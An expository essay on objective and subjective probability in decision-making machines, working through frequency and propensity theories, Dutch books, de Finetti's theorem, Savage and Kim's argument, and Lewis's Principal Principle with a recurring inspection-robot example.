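# Objective and subjective probability in decision-making AI: what makes a machine's credences correct

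## Chance, frequency and credence

Probability theory is the mathematical treatment of uncertainty, and people apply it to two different things. A physicist who gives a radium atom a probability of about 0.0004 of decaying within a year is describing the atom, and takes the number to hold whether or not anyone has thought about it. This is an *objective* probability. A doctor who is 80% sure of a diagnosis is stating a *subjective* probability, which describes her own confidence, since the patient either has the disease or does not. Philosophers still disagree about whether both kinds exist and which, if either, is basic.

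The distinction matters for artificial intelligence because a machine designed to act under uncertainty weights each possible outcome of an action by its probability, then picks the action with the best average outcome. The machine calculates these probabilities itself, which makes them subjective, but how well it does depends on what happens in the world. Kim (2024), in *Can Machines Learn the True Probabilities?*, holds that the probabilities in this design should be objective, and asks when a machine could come to have them. Answering that question requires an account of what an objective probability is and what it means for a machine to have a subjective one.

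### The rules both kinds obey

Objective and subjective probability follow the same mathematics. In the axioms that Andrey Kolmogorov published in 1933, no event has a probability below 0, an event that is certain has probability 1, and when two events cannot both happen, the probability that one or the other happens is the sum of their probabilities. Kolmogorov extended this addition rule to infinite lists of mutually exclusive events, an extension called countable additivity. The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti rejected it, and the disagreement matters because many theorems about endless runs of trials depend on countable additivity.

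The *conditional* probability of one event given another is the probability that both happen divided by the probability of the second. The philosopher Jon Williamson (2005) gives an example in *Philosophies of Probability*. If 45% of cars are more than ten years old, and 35% of all cars are that old and also broke down in the past year, then P(breakdown | old) is 0.35/0.45, or about 0.78.

These rules derive some probabilities from others, but on their own they fix only 1 for the certain and 0 for the impossible. Two assignments can therefore obey every axiom and disagree about nearly everything in between. Kim's notation distinguishes two such assignments. P, the true distribution, gives the probabilities with which the world is assumed to produce the data. Π, the machine's distribution, gives the machine's *credences*, or degrees of belief, over all possible sequences of data. Most senses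 in which a machine's credences could be called correct concern how Π relates to P.

### Frequencies and chances

The most concrete interpretation of P is a proportion. John Venn, writing in 1876 about male and female births, concluded that the probability simply is the proportion. Proportions are easy to measure, but they make poor probabilities when the record is short. A fair coin tossed only once, for example, has a heads-frequency of 0 or 1. Even over a long record, the proportion can differ from the probability, since a fair coin tossed a million times has a probability of only about 0.0008 of landing heads exactly half the time.

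Hans Reichenbach and Richard von Mises therefore defined probability as the limit that the relative frequency approaches in an infinite sequence of trials. Von Mises added a condition of disorder, which requires that the limit stay the same when trials are picked out by any rule based on earlier results. In effect, this rules out gambling systems. But nobody can observe an infinite sequence, and any finite record is compatible with any limit. Von Mises also accepted that a single case has no probability, so the phrase "probability of death" has no meaning when applied to one person. A machine that has to make a single decision about a particular patient or bridge gets no direct help from this kind of probability.

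The propensity theory is an attempt to fill the gap. Charles Sanders Peirce wrote in 1910 that a die has a "would-be", a property something like a habit. From 1957 onwards, Karl Popper developed the idea into a theory of physical dispositions that come in degrees. The disposition belongs to the set-up (this die, this box, this way of throwing) and produces the frequencies. If the throws are independent and the disposition stays the same, P itself assigns probability 1 to the frequency converging to the value of the disposition.

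Jon Williamson objects that this form of Popper's theory still covers only repeatable experiments, and he reserves the word *chance* for a physical probability that attaches to a single event. For convenience, this report uses the word more broadly, to mean any probability fixed by how the world is, whatever anyone believes. Which facts fix these probabilities is a further problem. On Popper's theory, a deterministic set-up has no propensities except 0 and 1.

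### Probabilities from evidence alone

An older tradition recognizes another kind of objective probability, which depends on evidence rather than physics. Pierre-Simon Laplace assigned equal probability to cases about which we are equally undecided. John Maynard Keynes, who criticized this rule, named it the principle of indifference. It gives clear answers for dice but can contradict itself elsewhere, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) shows. A factory makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. Indifference about length gives probability 1/2 to a side of at most half a foot. Cubes with such sides have faces of at most a quarter of a square foot, so indifference about area gives the same cubes probability 1/4, and indifference about volume gives them 1/8.

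Rudolf Carnap tried to rebuild the idea as a logic in which evidence supports a hypothesis to a definite degree, called the hypothesis's *logical probability*. For three objects, each of which may or may not be F, Carnap gave weight 1/4 to each possible number of Fs (none, one, two or three) and split each weight equally among the arrangements that yield that number. "All three are F" gets 1/4, and each of the three ways of having exactly two Fs gets 1/12. The probability that the third object is F starts at 1/2 and rises to 2/3 once the first turns out to be F.

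The scheme learns from experience, but so do infinitely many other weightings. Carnap later settled for a family of them, with a free parameter for how slowly the evidence outweighs the initial symmetry. Timothy Williamson (not Jon) has since defended probabilities on evidence without claiming that logic determines them. Frank Ramsey objected to Keynes that he could not perceive any such relations of probability between propositions, and that other people disagreed about what they were.

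### Credence and coherence

In 1926, Ramsey proposed instead treating probability as a particular agent's degree of belief, or credence. De Finetti defined an agent's credence in an event as the price, as a fraction of the prize, at which the agent would be equally willing to buy or sell a bet on that event.

Nothing so far stops an agent from having silly prices. Suppose that a machine's credence in rain tomorrow is 0.6, and its credence in no rain is also 0.6. It will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains, and another 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it does not, which comes to $1.20 for a certain dollar. A set of bets that guarantees a loss in this way is a *Dutch book*. Anyone whose credences break the axioms is open to one, and John Kemeny proved in 1955 that anyone whose credences obey them is not. Credences that obey the axioms are *coherent*. (The argument has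 soft spots. An agent may refuse to bet, for instance, or may set its buying price below its selling price.)

Bayesians disagree about what rationality requires beyond coherence. Subjective Bayesians in de Finetti's style add only a rule for learning, which says that when an agent becomes certain of some evidence, its new credences should be its old ones conditional on that evidence. Objective Bayesians want the evidence to narrow the permissible credences further, ideally to a single value. The subjective view permits startling credences because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a perfectly coherent agent can be certain that some particular sentence rules the universe. Coherence among credences corresponds to consistency among ordinary beliefs. An ordinary belief can be consistent with the believer's other beliefs and still be false, but on the strict subjectivist view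 credences have no counterpart to truth.

### Reading credences off choices

Cash bets are a crude way to measure an agent's credences. A dollar is worth less to a rich bettor than to a poor one, and some bets pay out only if money has become worthless. For example, during the solar eclipse of August 1999, a man in Britain placed a bet that would have paid him a million pounds if the world had ended.

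Ramsey's own method uses preferences of all kinds. It begins with an event N that the agent does not care about in itself. Suppose the agent prefers A to B, and yet is indifferent between "A if N, B if not" and "B if N, A if not". Then its credence in N must be 1/2. N now serves as a ruler for utilities: an outcome that the agent would as soon have as a gamble on N between A and B lies halfway between them in value, and further halvings refine the scale. With utilities in hand, take any event E, a good outcome b and a bad one w, and look for an outcome m such that the agent is indifferent between having m for certain and having b if E happens and w if it does not. If the agent maximizes expected utility, it follows that

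Π(E) = (u(m) − u(w)) / (u(b) − u(w)).

Suppose a robot can stop for an inspection, with utility u(m) = −10, or carry on, with utility u(b) = 0 if nothing fails and u(w) = −100 if something does. If the robot is indifferent between stopping and carrying on, its credence that nothing will fail is (−10 + 100)/(0 + 100) = 0.9, and its credence in a failure is 0.1.

Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that any agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms chooses as if it maximized expected utility with a unique probability function. He compared events by putting the same prize on each. An agent that would rather have the prize depend on rain than on snow thinks rain more probable. But real agents break the axioms. Neth (2023), in *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability*, describes an experiment in which most subjects preferred one lottery to another even though it gave them no better chance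 of reaching any level of prize and a worse chance of reaching some. These people still seem to have had credences, so Neth builds on Savage's comparisons under much weaker assumptions.

Neth also distinguishes two views of what such methods do. Constructivists hold that having a credence of 0.3 just means having certain preferences, while realists hold that the credence is a separate thing that the preferences help to measure. Realism has an extra appeal for machines, because an engineer can inspect a machine's internal state. If a variable in the robot's memory holds 0.1 for failure, it is natural to call that the robot's credence, and Kim identifies a machine's subjective probability with the probability function it calculates.

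This works as long as the stored number is the one that enters the choice. Suppose the robot stores 0.1, but another piece of its code doubles every risk before it compares the actions. The robot will behave like one with a credence of 0.2, and Ramsey's method would ascribe 0.2 to it. If the point of a credence is to guide action, as Ramsey thought, 0.2 seems the better candidate for the robot's credence. But a robot that kept 0.1 and counted a failure as costing 200 would make the same choice about the inspection, and we could distinguish the two only by observing further choices with other stakes. A trained neural network may have no variable labelled "probability of failure", in which case anyone who wants to know its credence has to start from its behaviour or its stated answers.

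### Cases where the numbers differ

Kim borrows an example from the philosopher Patrick Maher in which a coin has the same face on both sides. The machine knows this, but not which face it is. The chance of heads is 1 if the coin has two heads and 0 if it has two tails, and the long-run frequency of heads will match. The logical probability of heads is 1/2, because the evidence favours neither possibility. Coherence allows the machine's credence in heads to be any number from 0 to 1, as long as it equals the machine's credence that the coin has two heads. Most people would choose 1/2, even though they know for certain that the chance is not 1/2.

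The coin example also shows that "objective" is ambiguous. Kim counts chance, logical probability and relative frequency as objective, and lets P stand for any of them. But Kim also defines the true probability as the one by which the actual data arise, and a coin that always lands heads does not produce its data with a probability of 1/2 on each toss. P must therefore be the chance here, or the corresponding frequency.

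Suppose a fair coin has landed and is hidden under someone's hand. Before the toss, the chance of heads was 1/2 (setting determinism aside). Now it is either 1 or 0. A machine that has not seen the coin has no reason to move its credence from 1/2.

Credences can also concern mathematical facts, which no physical process determines. Nobody has computed the 10³⁰th decimal digit of pi, so a machine might sensibly give credence 1/10 to its being a 7, even though mathematics already determines whether it is. This credence is incoherent if the probability axioms extend to mathematical truths, because they would then require certainty about whatever could not be otherwise. No actual machine has the unlimited computing power that perfect coherence in this sense would require.

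*Probability is in the Mind* argues that a coin flip has no "real probability", and that only the robot and the onlooker, who have different partial information, assign probabilities to it. The cases above do not force that conclusion. A credence of 1/2 can be reasonable when the chance is 0 or 1, but this is not evidence that chances are unreal, and the radium atom still has to be explained.

### De Finetti's theorem

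De Finetti denied that chances exist. In the preface to his *Theory of Probability* (1974), he wrote that "probability does not exist", meaning that it does not exist outside the minds of those who make judgments. He therefore had to explain why statisticians succeed when they assume a coin has an unknown chance of heads and estimate it from data, and he did so with a theorem from the 1930s.

Call an agent's credences about a series of tosses *exchangeable* if the order of the results makes no difference to them, so that heads-heads-tails gets the same credence as tails-heads-heads, and likewise for series of every length. This is a condition on Π alone and makes no mention of chance. De Finetti proved that if the credences are exchangeable over a series that could continue without end, then there is exactly one weighting μ of the numbers θ between 0 and 1 such that, for any particular sequence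 of n tosses with k heads,

Π(sequence) = ∫ θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dμ(θ).

The expression under the integral is the probability of the sequence if the tosses are independent and each has chance θ of heads. So an agent who ignores the order of the tosses has the same credences about them as an agent who thinks the coin has a fixed but unknown chance of heads, with μ as the credences about its value.

Different weightings produce very different agents. If μ puts all its weight on θ = 1/2, the agent is sure that the coin is fair and still gives heads a credence of 1/2 after a hundred heads in a row. For the same-faced coin, an even-handed agent puts half the weight on θ = 0 and half on θ = 1. It also starts with a credence of 1/2 in heads, but it becomes certain after a single toss. If μ spreads the weight evenly over all values of θ, the credence in heads after k heads in n tosses is (k + 1)/(n + 2).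 Laplace had already proposed this rule for an unbroken run of heads. The formula also gives Carnap's numbers for the three objects, including 2/3.

De Finetti took the theorem to show that chance is dispensable, since talk of an unknown θ is shorthand for a symmetry in someone's opinions. A believer in chance can accept the mathematics and reply that the symmetry is reasonable only because the coin has a stable disposition. The theorem cannot settle this dispute, and it does not guarantee that the symmetry suits a particular coin. If a device strictly alternates heads and tails, the agent with the even weighting will forecast values close to 1/2 forever and never detect the pattern, because an exchangeable agent's forecasts depend only on the numbers of heads and tails so far, not their order.

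Some positions fall between the objective and subjective views. Vovk (2023), in *Logic of subjective probability*, argues that impersonal probabilities acquire features of objective ones once they have passed enough tests. He cites what he calls Jeffreys's law, which says that two forecasters who both succeed must issue forecasts close to each other. Kim avoids the metaphysics by stating everything conditionally. If there are no true probabilities, then no machine can learn them. "Nature", as the source of the data, is a metaphor in Kim's paper.

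### Forecasting day by day

Formal work on machine forecasters, including Kim's, mostly uses the same simple set-up. At the end of each day t, the machine forecasts some event Aₜ₊₁ of the next day, such as rain. The forecast is its credence in that event given the history hₜ, the facts up to that point, written Π(Aₜ₊₁ | hₜ). The next day's outcome, 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, joins the history, and the machine forecasts again.

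A distribution over whole sequences contains all the daily forecasts, and multiplying the probabilities forecast for each day's outcomes after every possible history recovers the distribution. If the machine gives 0.3 to rain on the first day, 0.5 to rain on the second given rain on the first, and 0.6 to a dry third day after two wet ones, then Π(rain, rain, dry) is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.09. The true distribution factors in the same way into daily probabilities P(Aₜ₊₁ | hₜ).

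The machine receives only the outcomes, not these true values. A single wet day is compatible with every true probability of rain except 0.

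## Expected utility and the probabilities it needs

To turn its forecasts into choices, a machine also needs some measure of how good or bad each outcome would be. Let u be that measure, and suppose that act a leads to outcome a(s) when the world is in state s. The *expected utility* of the act is

EU(a) = Σₛ p(s) u(a(s)),

where the sum runs over all the states and p(s) is the probability of each. The rule is to choose an act with the highest total. The robot in the earlier example pays 10 to stop for inspection and loses 100 in a failure, so carrying on has an expected utility of −100p, where p is the probability of a failure. The robot should therefore stop when p is above 0.1.

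This formula works with any numbers that obey the probability axioms, whether they are chances or credences. The main theories of expected utility differ over where the numbers come from.

### Probabilities given and probabilities derived

In their 1944 book, which founded game theory, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern assumed that the probabilities come with the options. An agent in their theory chooses between *lotteries*, which are lists of outcomes with a probability attached to each. Their axioms require the agent to rank all lotteries consistently. The ranking must also be continuous, so if L is better than M and M is better than N, some mixture of L and N is as good as M. Finally, the ranking must ignore common parts, so an agent that prefers L to M still does after the same fraction of each is replaced by a third lottery. Any agent that satisfies the axioms ranks lotteries by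 their expected utility, Σ p(x)u(x), for some utility function u that is unique apart from its zero point and unit. They interpreted the probabilities as long-run frequencies, but noted that someone who disliked that interpretation could try to derive probability and utility together.

Calculating expected utility from known probabilities suits a casino, where anyone can work out the odds from the layout of the wheel, but a robot with a worn joint has no such odds to start from. Decision theorists often use *risk* for choices with known objective probabilities and *uncertainty* for choices where the agent has to judge the probabilities itself, a distinction that appears in the survey *Decision Theory*.

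Savage's theory deals with uncertainty, where the agent is not given probabilities. An act assigns an outcome to each state, and the agent ranks the acts. His best-known axiom, the sure-thing principle, requires the agent, when comparing two acts, to ignore any states in which they have the same outcome. If the ranking also satisfies several further axioms, it determines the agent's probabilities, which von Neumann and Morgenstern had to assume.

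Savage's probability function is unique only if each outcome is worth the same to the agent in every state. Suppose a robot has a credence of 0.1 in a failure. We could also describe it as having a credence of 0.2, if we halve all its utilities in the failure state and multiply those in the other state by 1.125. Each product of credence and utility stays the same (0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 and 0.8 × 1.125 = 0.9), so the robot would make the same choices under either description, at any stakes. Only the first description fits Savage's assumption, because the second makes an outcome's utility depend on the state.

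Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann combined the two approaches in 1963. They imagined a horse race whose result determines which roulette wheel the agent gets to spin. The agent has credences about the horses, while the wheels have known chances. If pₛ(x) is the chance of prize x on the wheel that goes with state s, then

EU(a) = Σₛ Π(s) Σₓ pₛ(x) u(x).

The wheels make credences easy to measure. An experimenter can offer the robot a choice between a prize if its joint holds and the same prize with a chance of r on a wheel, then adjust r until the robot is indifferent. That r is the robot's credence that the joint will hold. In *Letters from Long Ago*, a paper on causal decision theory, expected utility has a similar structure, with credences weighting the possible worlds and chances weighting the outcomes within each world.

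The method assumes that the agent values a wheel at the average utility of its prizes, weighted by their chances. Stefánsson and Bradley, in *How Valuable are Chances?*, call this assumption Linearity and prove that it follows from the Principal Principle and Chance Neutrality. The Principal Principle says, roughly, that an agent that knows an event's chance should adopt it as its credence. Chance Neutrality says that once the agent knows whether something is true, the chance it had of being true should make no practical difference. Someone rejects Chance Neutrality if they think that the loser of a draw for a scarce medicine has less to complain about if she had a fair chance of winning. Stefánsson and Bradley argue that rationality does not require Linearity, so even an agent that knows all the chances may have reasons not to weight outcomes by them in the standard way.

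### Averages taken by the environment

Reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns from rewards, seems to use chances directly. Its standard model is the *Markov decision process*. The machine is in some situation s (researchers call this a state, though it is not a state in Savage's sense), takes an action a, receives a reward r(s, a), and moves to a new situation s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). These transition probabilities belong to the environment. The value of a situation is the largest total reward that the machine can expect from there on, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ below 1:

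V(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ].

The environment therefore determines which policy, or rule for choosing an action in each situation, is best. A machine can be certain that a different policy is best and still be wrong.

The formula defines the target, but the learner usually does not know P. Some systems estimate the transition probabilities and plan with the estimates, so they compute their values with Π. Others just keep a running estimate of how well each action has worked. Suppose the inspection robot carries on in 50 similar runs and something fails in 8. The average utility of carrying on is −16, which is worse than −10, so the robot stops from then on. It stores no probability of failure, but the average already reflects how often failures happened.

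This robot uses a sample rather than the objective probability. If the chance of failure is 0.08, the average for carrying on should be −8 and the robot should not stop. But if it happens to see 8 failures in 50, where 4 would be typical, it will stop every time and never collect the further data that would correct its estimate. The standard guarantees that such estimates converge on the right values assume, among other things, that the learner keeps trying every action and that the environment's probabilities stay the same.

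### The argument for objective probabilities

Kim argues that the design of these machines already commits their builders to objective probabilities. Spelled out, the argument runs as follows.

1. Engineers design machines that face uncertainty to choose so as to reach the best expected outcomes.
2. Expectations rest on true facts about the environment in which the machine acts.
3. True objective probability functions can encode those facts in the machine's model.
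4. So the probabilities in the model should be interpreted objectively.

Kim supports this with the example of causes. Most people think it is an objective matter whether one physical event causes another, so a model that represents causes with probabilities should include an objective probability function. For instance, the probability that smoking gives someone lung cancer does not depend on anyone's opinion.

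The argument's weak point is the word "expected", because an expectation is an average weighted by a probability function, and there are two such functions here. Let EU_Π be an act's expected utility by the machine's credences, and EU_P its expected utility by the true probabilities. A machine that chooses by calculation maximizes EU_Π. But EU_Π depends only on the machine's credences and utilities, not on facts about the environment, however badly the credences fit the world. EU_P does depend on those facts, but if the argument is about EU_P, its first premise describes what the engineers hope the machine maximizes, which may differ from what it calculates. The argument needs "expected" to mean the same thing throughout, and either meaning makes one of its premises doubtful.

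A better version starts from what the engineers want, which is choices that maximize EU_P. Their machine maximizes EU_Π. Suppose the price of inspection, c, varies. The robot carries on when 100 times its credence in a failure is less than c, but carrying on has the higher EU_P when 100 times the chance of a failure is less than c. If the credence is 0.05 and the chance is 0.2, the robot chooses wrongly at every price between 5 and 20. Any gap between credence and chance creates a range of prices like this, so an engineer who wants the robot to choose well at every price needs its credence to equal the chance.

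This is a good reason to want Π to match P, but it does not make Π an objective probability. If the chance of failure rises overnight and nothing updates the robot, it will keep acting on the old number, because the number it acts on is its credence. Kim's theorems about when a machine can learn the true probabilities need only the weaker claim that if a machine has learned P, its Π must equal P.

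Kim cites Sandroni, Blume and Easley, and Cogley and Sargent as economists who define a rational agent as one whose subjective distribution equals the true one. In Savage's usage, a rational agent can be badly wrong about the chances. Both are stipulations about the word "rational", and neither can show which probabilities the expected-utility rule needs.

### Betty's coin

Philosophers have defended the objective side without reference to machines. D. H. Mellor published "Objective Decision Making" in 1983, and his *Matters of metaphysics* (1991) argues for an objective interpretation of normative decision theory, the theory of how agents ought to choose. Beebee and Papineau (1997) make a fuller case in *Probability as a Guide to Life*. They imagine Betty, who knows what everyone knows about ordinary coins but has a credence of 0.9 that one will land heads. If she stakes £5 to win £1 on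 heads, she can expect to gain 40p by her own credences, but with a fair coin she will lose £2 on average.

Betty maximizes her expected utility, and Beebee and Papineau accept that she is subjectively rational. She need not have any false belief either, because she can have a credence of 0.9 in heads without having any view about the objective probability of heads. Her credences are still faulty, however, and Beebee and Papineau call the fault *prudential*, meaning that these are the wrong degrees of belief to act on, given what she wants. They separate this from the question of which credences her evidence supports. Giving up smoking is the right thing to do for someone who wants to avoid cancer, even if she has never heard of the connection. In the same sense, a credence can be the right one to act on even if the agent has no way to find that out.

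An agent can have a credence of α without believing that the true probability is α, as Betty does. It can even be certain that the true probability is not α, like a machine that gives 1/2 to heads on a coin that it knows has the same face on both sides, but not which face. Kim equates the credence with the belief because Kim wants machine learning to be a kind of knowledge, which requires a proposition for the machine to know. When the machine calculates a probability of α, Kim credits it with a "belief analogue" that the true probability is α, which is true exactly when Π equals P. This holds for machines whose outputs are meant as estimates of P, but the expected-utility formula doesn't require the outputs to be such estimates.

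Beebee and Papineau consider defining a good bet as one that makes money, but reject the idea because good bets sometimes lose. A good bet need not make money in the long run either, since any finite run can be unlucky. They conclude that a good choice is the one with the highest *objective* expected utility, and that nothing further can be said to explain why. They note that earlier philosophers, including Peirce, reached the same conclusion. Their argument therefore rests on a strong intuition about cases like Betty's. Someone who does not believe in objective probabilities will not accept that her bets are bad because they fail to maximize objective expected utility.

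### Savage's reply

On Savage's approach, Betty needs only her credences to make a rational choice. His theory contains no P, and its axioms refer only to the agent's preferences. He saw the theory as a way for people to check their own decisions for inconsistency, and consistent preferences are compatible with any coherent credences. Savage's connection between credence and choice is now so central to the subjective view that, according to the reference entry *Bayesianism*, one can define the view by its account of rational decision as well as by its account of rational belief.

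The best argument for this position is that the alternative gives the agent no usable instruction. A robot told to choose by the true probability of failure can only consult its model and use the number it finds there, as it was already doing. An instruction to gather more data or distrust a particular sensor would help, but a Savage-style robot can follow such instructions too.

The objective rule also does not apply to some choices an agent has to make, because there is no objective probability for it to use. Beebee and Papineau describe a black box that makes coins, about which the agent knows nothing else. They doubt that any law fixes a probability of heads for coins from such boxes in general, and they accept that in this case there is no correct credence to act on. If someone offers a bet on the next coin, the agent still has to accept or decline it. Savage's version of the expected-utility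 rule applies to that choice, but it requires only that the agent's probabilities be coherent.

A drawback of this reply is that a robot passes all of Savage's tests whether its credence in a failure is 0.05, 0.12 or 0.9. This may be tolerable for a person, since Savage meant the theory for people who already have opinions and want to make them coherent. But the people who build a robot decide how it forms its opinions and have to deal with the failures, so they have reason to prefer some coherent robots to others.

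### Guidance and evaluation

One natural way to reconcile the two sides is to have the machine choose using its credences, Π, since it can use nothing else, and to evaluate the choice using the true probabilities, P. In the inspection example, suppose the chance of failure is 0.2 and consider four robots that differ only in their credences.

| Credence in a failure | Choice | Cost the robot expects | Average cost at a chance of 0.2 | Loss from the error |
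|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | carry on | 5 | 20 | 10 |
| 0.12 | stop | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.20 | stop | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.90 | stop | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The robot with a credence of 0.05 carries on because it expects to lose 5 by doing so and 10 by stopping. Carrying on actually loses 20 on average, so the robot's error adds 10 to its average loss per run. The robot with a credence of 0.12 is also wrong, but its error adds nothing to its loss because it stops. The same is true of a robot with a credence of 0.9, even though 0.9 is much further from the chance than 0.05 is. If a robot has only this decision to make, its credence only needs to be on the same side of 0.1 as the chance.

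Overestimating the chance can also cause losses. If the chance is 0.02, a robot with a credence of 0.12 stops and pays 10 to avoid an average loss of 2. If the chance is 0.2 but inspection now costs 15, the threshold rises to 0.15. The robot with a credence of 0.12 then carries on and loses 20 on average, which is 5 more than it would have paid for inspection. Whether a wrong credence does harm depends on the decisions the machine will face, which its designers may not know in advance.

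This division of labour settles much of the dispute. Savage is right that the robot needs only Π to make a choice. Kim, Beebee and Papineau are right that choosing in this way does not make the choice a good one, since the first robot loses 10 and that loss appears in none of its calculations. The two claims are compatible, but this reconciliation does not extend to Kim's conclusion, because it applies the objective reading to the probabilities in the machine's model, which are the ones that guide its choices.

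Savage might not accept even this much. He could reply that the engineer who says the chance is 0.2 is also only stating an opinion, perhaps one formed from a thousand earlier runs. What the table calls evaluation by P would then be evaluation by a better-informed Π. The two accounts often lead to the same decision, since the engineer will scrap the robot whose credence is 0.05 on either one. They differ when everyone is wrong, for example if all the engineers share the credence of 0.05 and the chance is 0.2. A believer in chances can then say that the robot is making a harmful mistake that nobody has noticed yet, whereas a subjectivist can say that there will probably be complaints later only by adopting a credence that nobody in the example has.

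### Paying to find out

A purely subjective robot may still have a reason of its own to look for the true probability. Frank Ramsey, and later the statistician I. J. Good, proved that free information never lowers an agent's expected utility, and raises it if the information might change what the agent does. Beebee and Papineau illustrate this with three closed boxes, each with a 1/3 chance of containing the only ball. A player can bet £2 and get back £5 if the ball is in box 1. The bet returns £1.67 on average, so she should decline it. But suppose she may look in box 3 first. One time in three she will see the ball there and decline. Otherwise the probability of box 1 rises to 1/2, the bet returns £2.50 on average, and she should accept. Looking first is therefore worth 33p to her on average (two-thirds of 50p), while deciding at once is worth nothing.

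The same reasoning applies to the robot. Suppose its credence of 0.05 in a failure is an average of two possibilities: it has credence 0.8 that the chance of failure is 0.0125, and credence 0.2 that the chance is 0.2. If it decides now, it carries on, with an expected loss of 5. If a test can reveal the chance first, it will carry on if the chance is 0.0125, with an expected loss of 1.25, and stop if the chance is 0.2, with a loss of 10. Its expected loss falls to 0.8 × 1.25 + 0.2 × 10 = 3, so it should accept a loss of up to 2 to run the test. If the chance is in fact 0.2, the test prevents the error in the first row of the table.

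A second robot, certain that the chance is 0.05, makes the same choice about the inspection but assigns the test no value, because it expects to learn nothing from it. The Ramsey–Good theorem measures the value of information by the agent's present probabilities, and if these are bad enough, the agent will turn down the test it needs. Savage's axioms permit both robots, but an engineer who cannot supply the right credence can at least avoid building the one that is certain of the chance.

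### Which objective probability?

Objectivists still disagree among themselves. Beebee and Papineau describe a machine that makes two kinds of device at random, each with a chance of 1/2. Device A prints "heads" with a chance of 0.8, and device B with a chance of 0.2. An agent has a device from the machine but does not know which kind it is. Someone offers her a bet that wins her £2 if it prints "heads" and loses her £1 if it doesn't. Relative to what she knows, the probability of "heads" is 0.5, so she should accept, with an expected gain of 50p. But the device is in fact a B, so given its actual chance of printing "heads", the bet loses her 40p on average.

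Under Kim's P, the right number is 0.2, and she should have declined the bet. Kim makes P conditional on all the true facts up to the present, whether or not anyone knows them, because a probability conditional on known facts would vary from person to person. Beebee and Papineau reply that she chose correctly. They compare her with Dorinda, who accepts the same bet on a device that she knows to have a chance of exactly 0.5. People who make the first bet will do just as well as people who make Dorinda's, so if Dorinda's bet is good, the first one is too.

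Beebee and Papineau therefore hold that the correct credence is the objective probability of the outcome *relative to the agent's knowledge* of the situation, which they call the relative principle. They argue that this probability is still objective because devices from this machine do print "heads" with a probability of 0.5, whatever the agent believes. Her knowledge only determines which of many such facts applies to her. Mellor reached a similar answer by another route. According to Beebee and Papineau, he held that a single outcome can have several chances, one for each kind of trial that produces it (a run of the machine, or a run of this device), and that the agent should act on the one she knows.

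The relative probability need not equal any chance a device has ever had. Suppose the agent's device prints "heads" twice. The credence that the device is an A rises to 16/17, and the probability of "heads" next time is 13/17, or about 0.76. The chance of "heads" was 0.5 before the machine made the device, and it has been 0.8 or 0.2 ever since.

For the inspection robot, the choice of standard changes what counts as a mistake. If it is already determined whether the joint will fail, the probability of failure relative to all the facts is 0 or 1. By that standard, the robot should stop only when the joint would fail. If one run in five would end in a failure, a robot that managed this would lose 2 per run on average. A robot that knows only that one joint in five fails does best by stopping every time, which loses 10 per run. Four in five of those stops are mistakes by the all-facts standard,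 but none are mistakes by the relative standard. Engineers can use the all-facts standard to work out what a better sensor would be worth (here at most 8 per run), but they need the relative standard to judge how well the robot uses the sensors it has.

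## The Principal Principle: letting credence follow chance

The philosopher David Lewis introduced the Principal Principle, the rule that ties credence to known chances, in his 1980 paper *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance*. He chose the name because he thought the rule captured all we know about chance. Lewis called himself a subjectivist, but unlike de Finetti he believed in objective chance, and he wanted to know how beliefs about it should affect other beliefs.

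Let Π be any reasonable set of initial credences, meaning those an agent starts with before it has any evidence. Let A be an event, x a number from 0 to 1, and E some evidence that is *admissible* at time t. Then

Π(A | the chance of A at t is x, and E) = x.

### Admissible evidence

Lewis explained admissibility with a coin that someone will toss at noon. You are sure that the chance of heads is 50%, so your credence in heads should be 50%. Now you learn that the coin's weight is off-centre, that it landed heads in 86 of its last 100 tosses, and that coins just like it land heads about 90% of the time. If you somehow remain sure that the chance is 50% this time, your credence should stay at 50%. Evidence of this kind bears on the outcome only by bearing on the chance, and you have already made up your mind about the chance. (You may be unreasonable to hold on to that certainty, but Lewis's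 question is what follows if you do.)

In the afternoon, a witness tells you that the coin fell heads. If such witnesses are right 95% of the time, your credence in heads should be 0.95, even though you are as sure as ever that the chance just before noon was 50%. The report is direct evidence of the outcome rather than evidence about its chance, so it is inadmissible and the Principle does not apply.

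Lewis had no definition of admissibility, but he suggested that facts about history up to time t and hypotheses about how chances depend on history are generally admissible. The time matters because chances change. In one of his examples, a walker enters a labyrinth at 11:00 and tosses a coin at each fork. Her chance of reaching the centre by noon might be 42% at the start, 26% at 11:30 after some bad turns, and 78% at 11:45. At 11:00, the information that her chance will have fallen to 26% by 11:30 is inadmissible, because it is evidence about how some of the tosses will land.

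The Principle needs the restriction to admissible evidence because, without it, the witness's report would require a credence of 0.95 and the known chance would require 0.5.

### When the agent does not know the chance

A machine is rarely certain of a chance. Suppose it divides its credence among several hypotheses, on which the chance of A is x₁, x₂ and so on, and has no inadmissible evidence. By the probability axioms, its credence in A is the sum, over the hypotheses, of its credence in each one times its credence in A given that one. The Principle sets the second factor equal to xᵢ, so

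Π(A) = Σᵢ Π(the chance of A is xᵢ) xᵢ.

The machine's credence should equal the *expected chance*, the average of the possible chances weighted by its credence in each. In Lewis's example, an agent has credence 0.27 that the chance of heads is 0.5, 0.22 that it is 0.35, and 0.51 that it is 0.8. Its credence in heads should be 0.135 + 0.077 + 0.408, or 0.62.

For the coin with the same face on both sides, the possible chances of heads are 0 and 1. An agent that gives each a credence of 1/2 should have a credence of 1/2 in heads, even though it can be certain that the chance is not 1/2. If it tried to match the chance by guessing heads and raising its credence to 1, it would be willing to pay 90 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the coin lands heads. If two-headed and two-tailed coins are equally common, agents who do this gain 10 cents half the time and lose 90 cents the other half, for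 an average loss of 40 cents.

So rationality cannot require an agent's credence to equal the chance. Lewis warned against reading the Principle that way. The x in it stands for a particular number. He pointed out that replacing x with "the chance of A, whatever it is" would absurdly require anyone facing a fair coin to have a credence of 1/2 in heads, even if they did not think the coin was fair.

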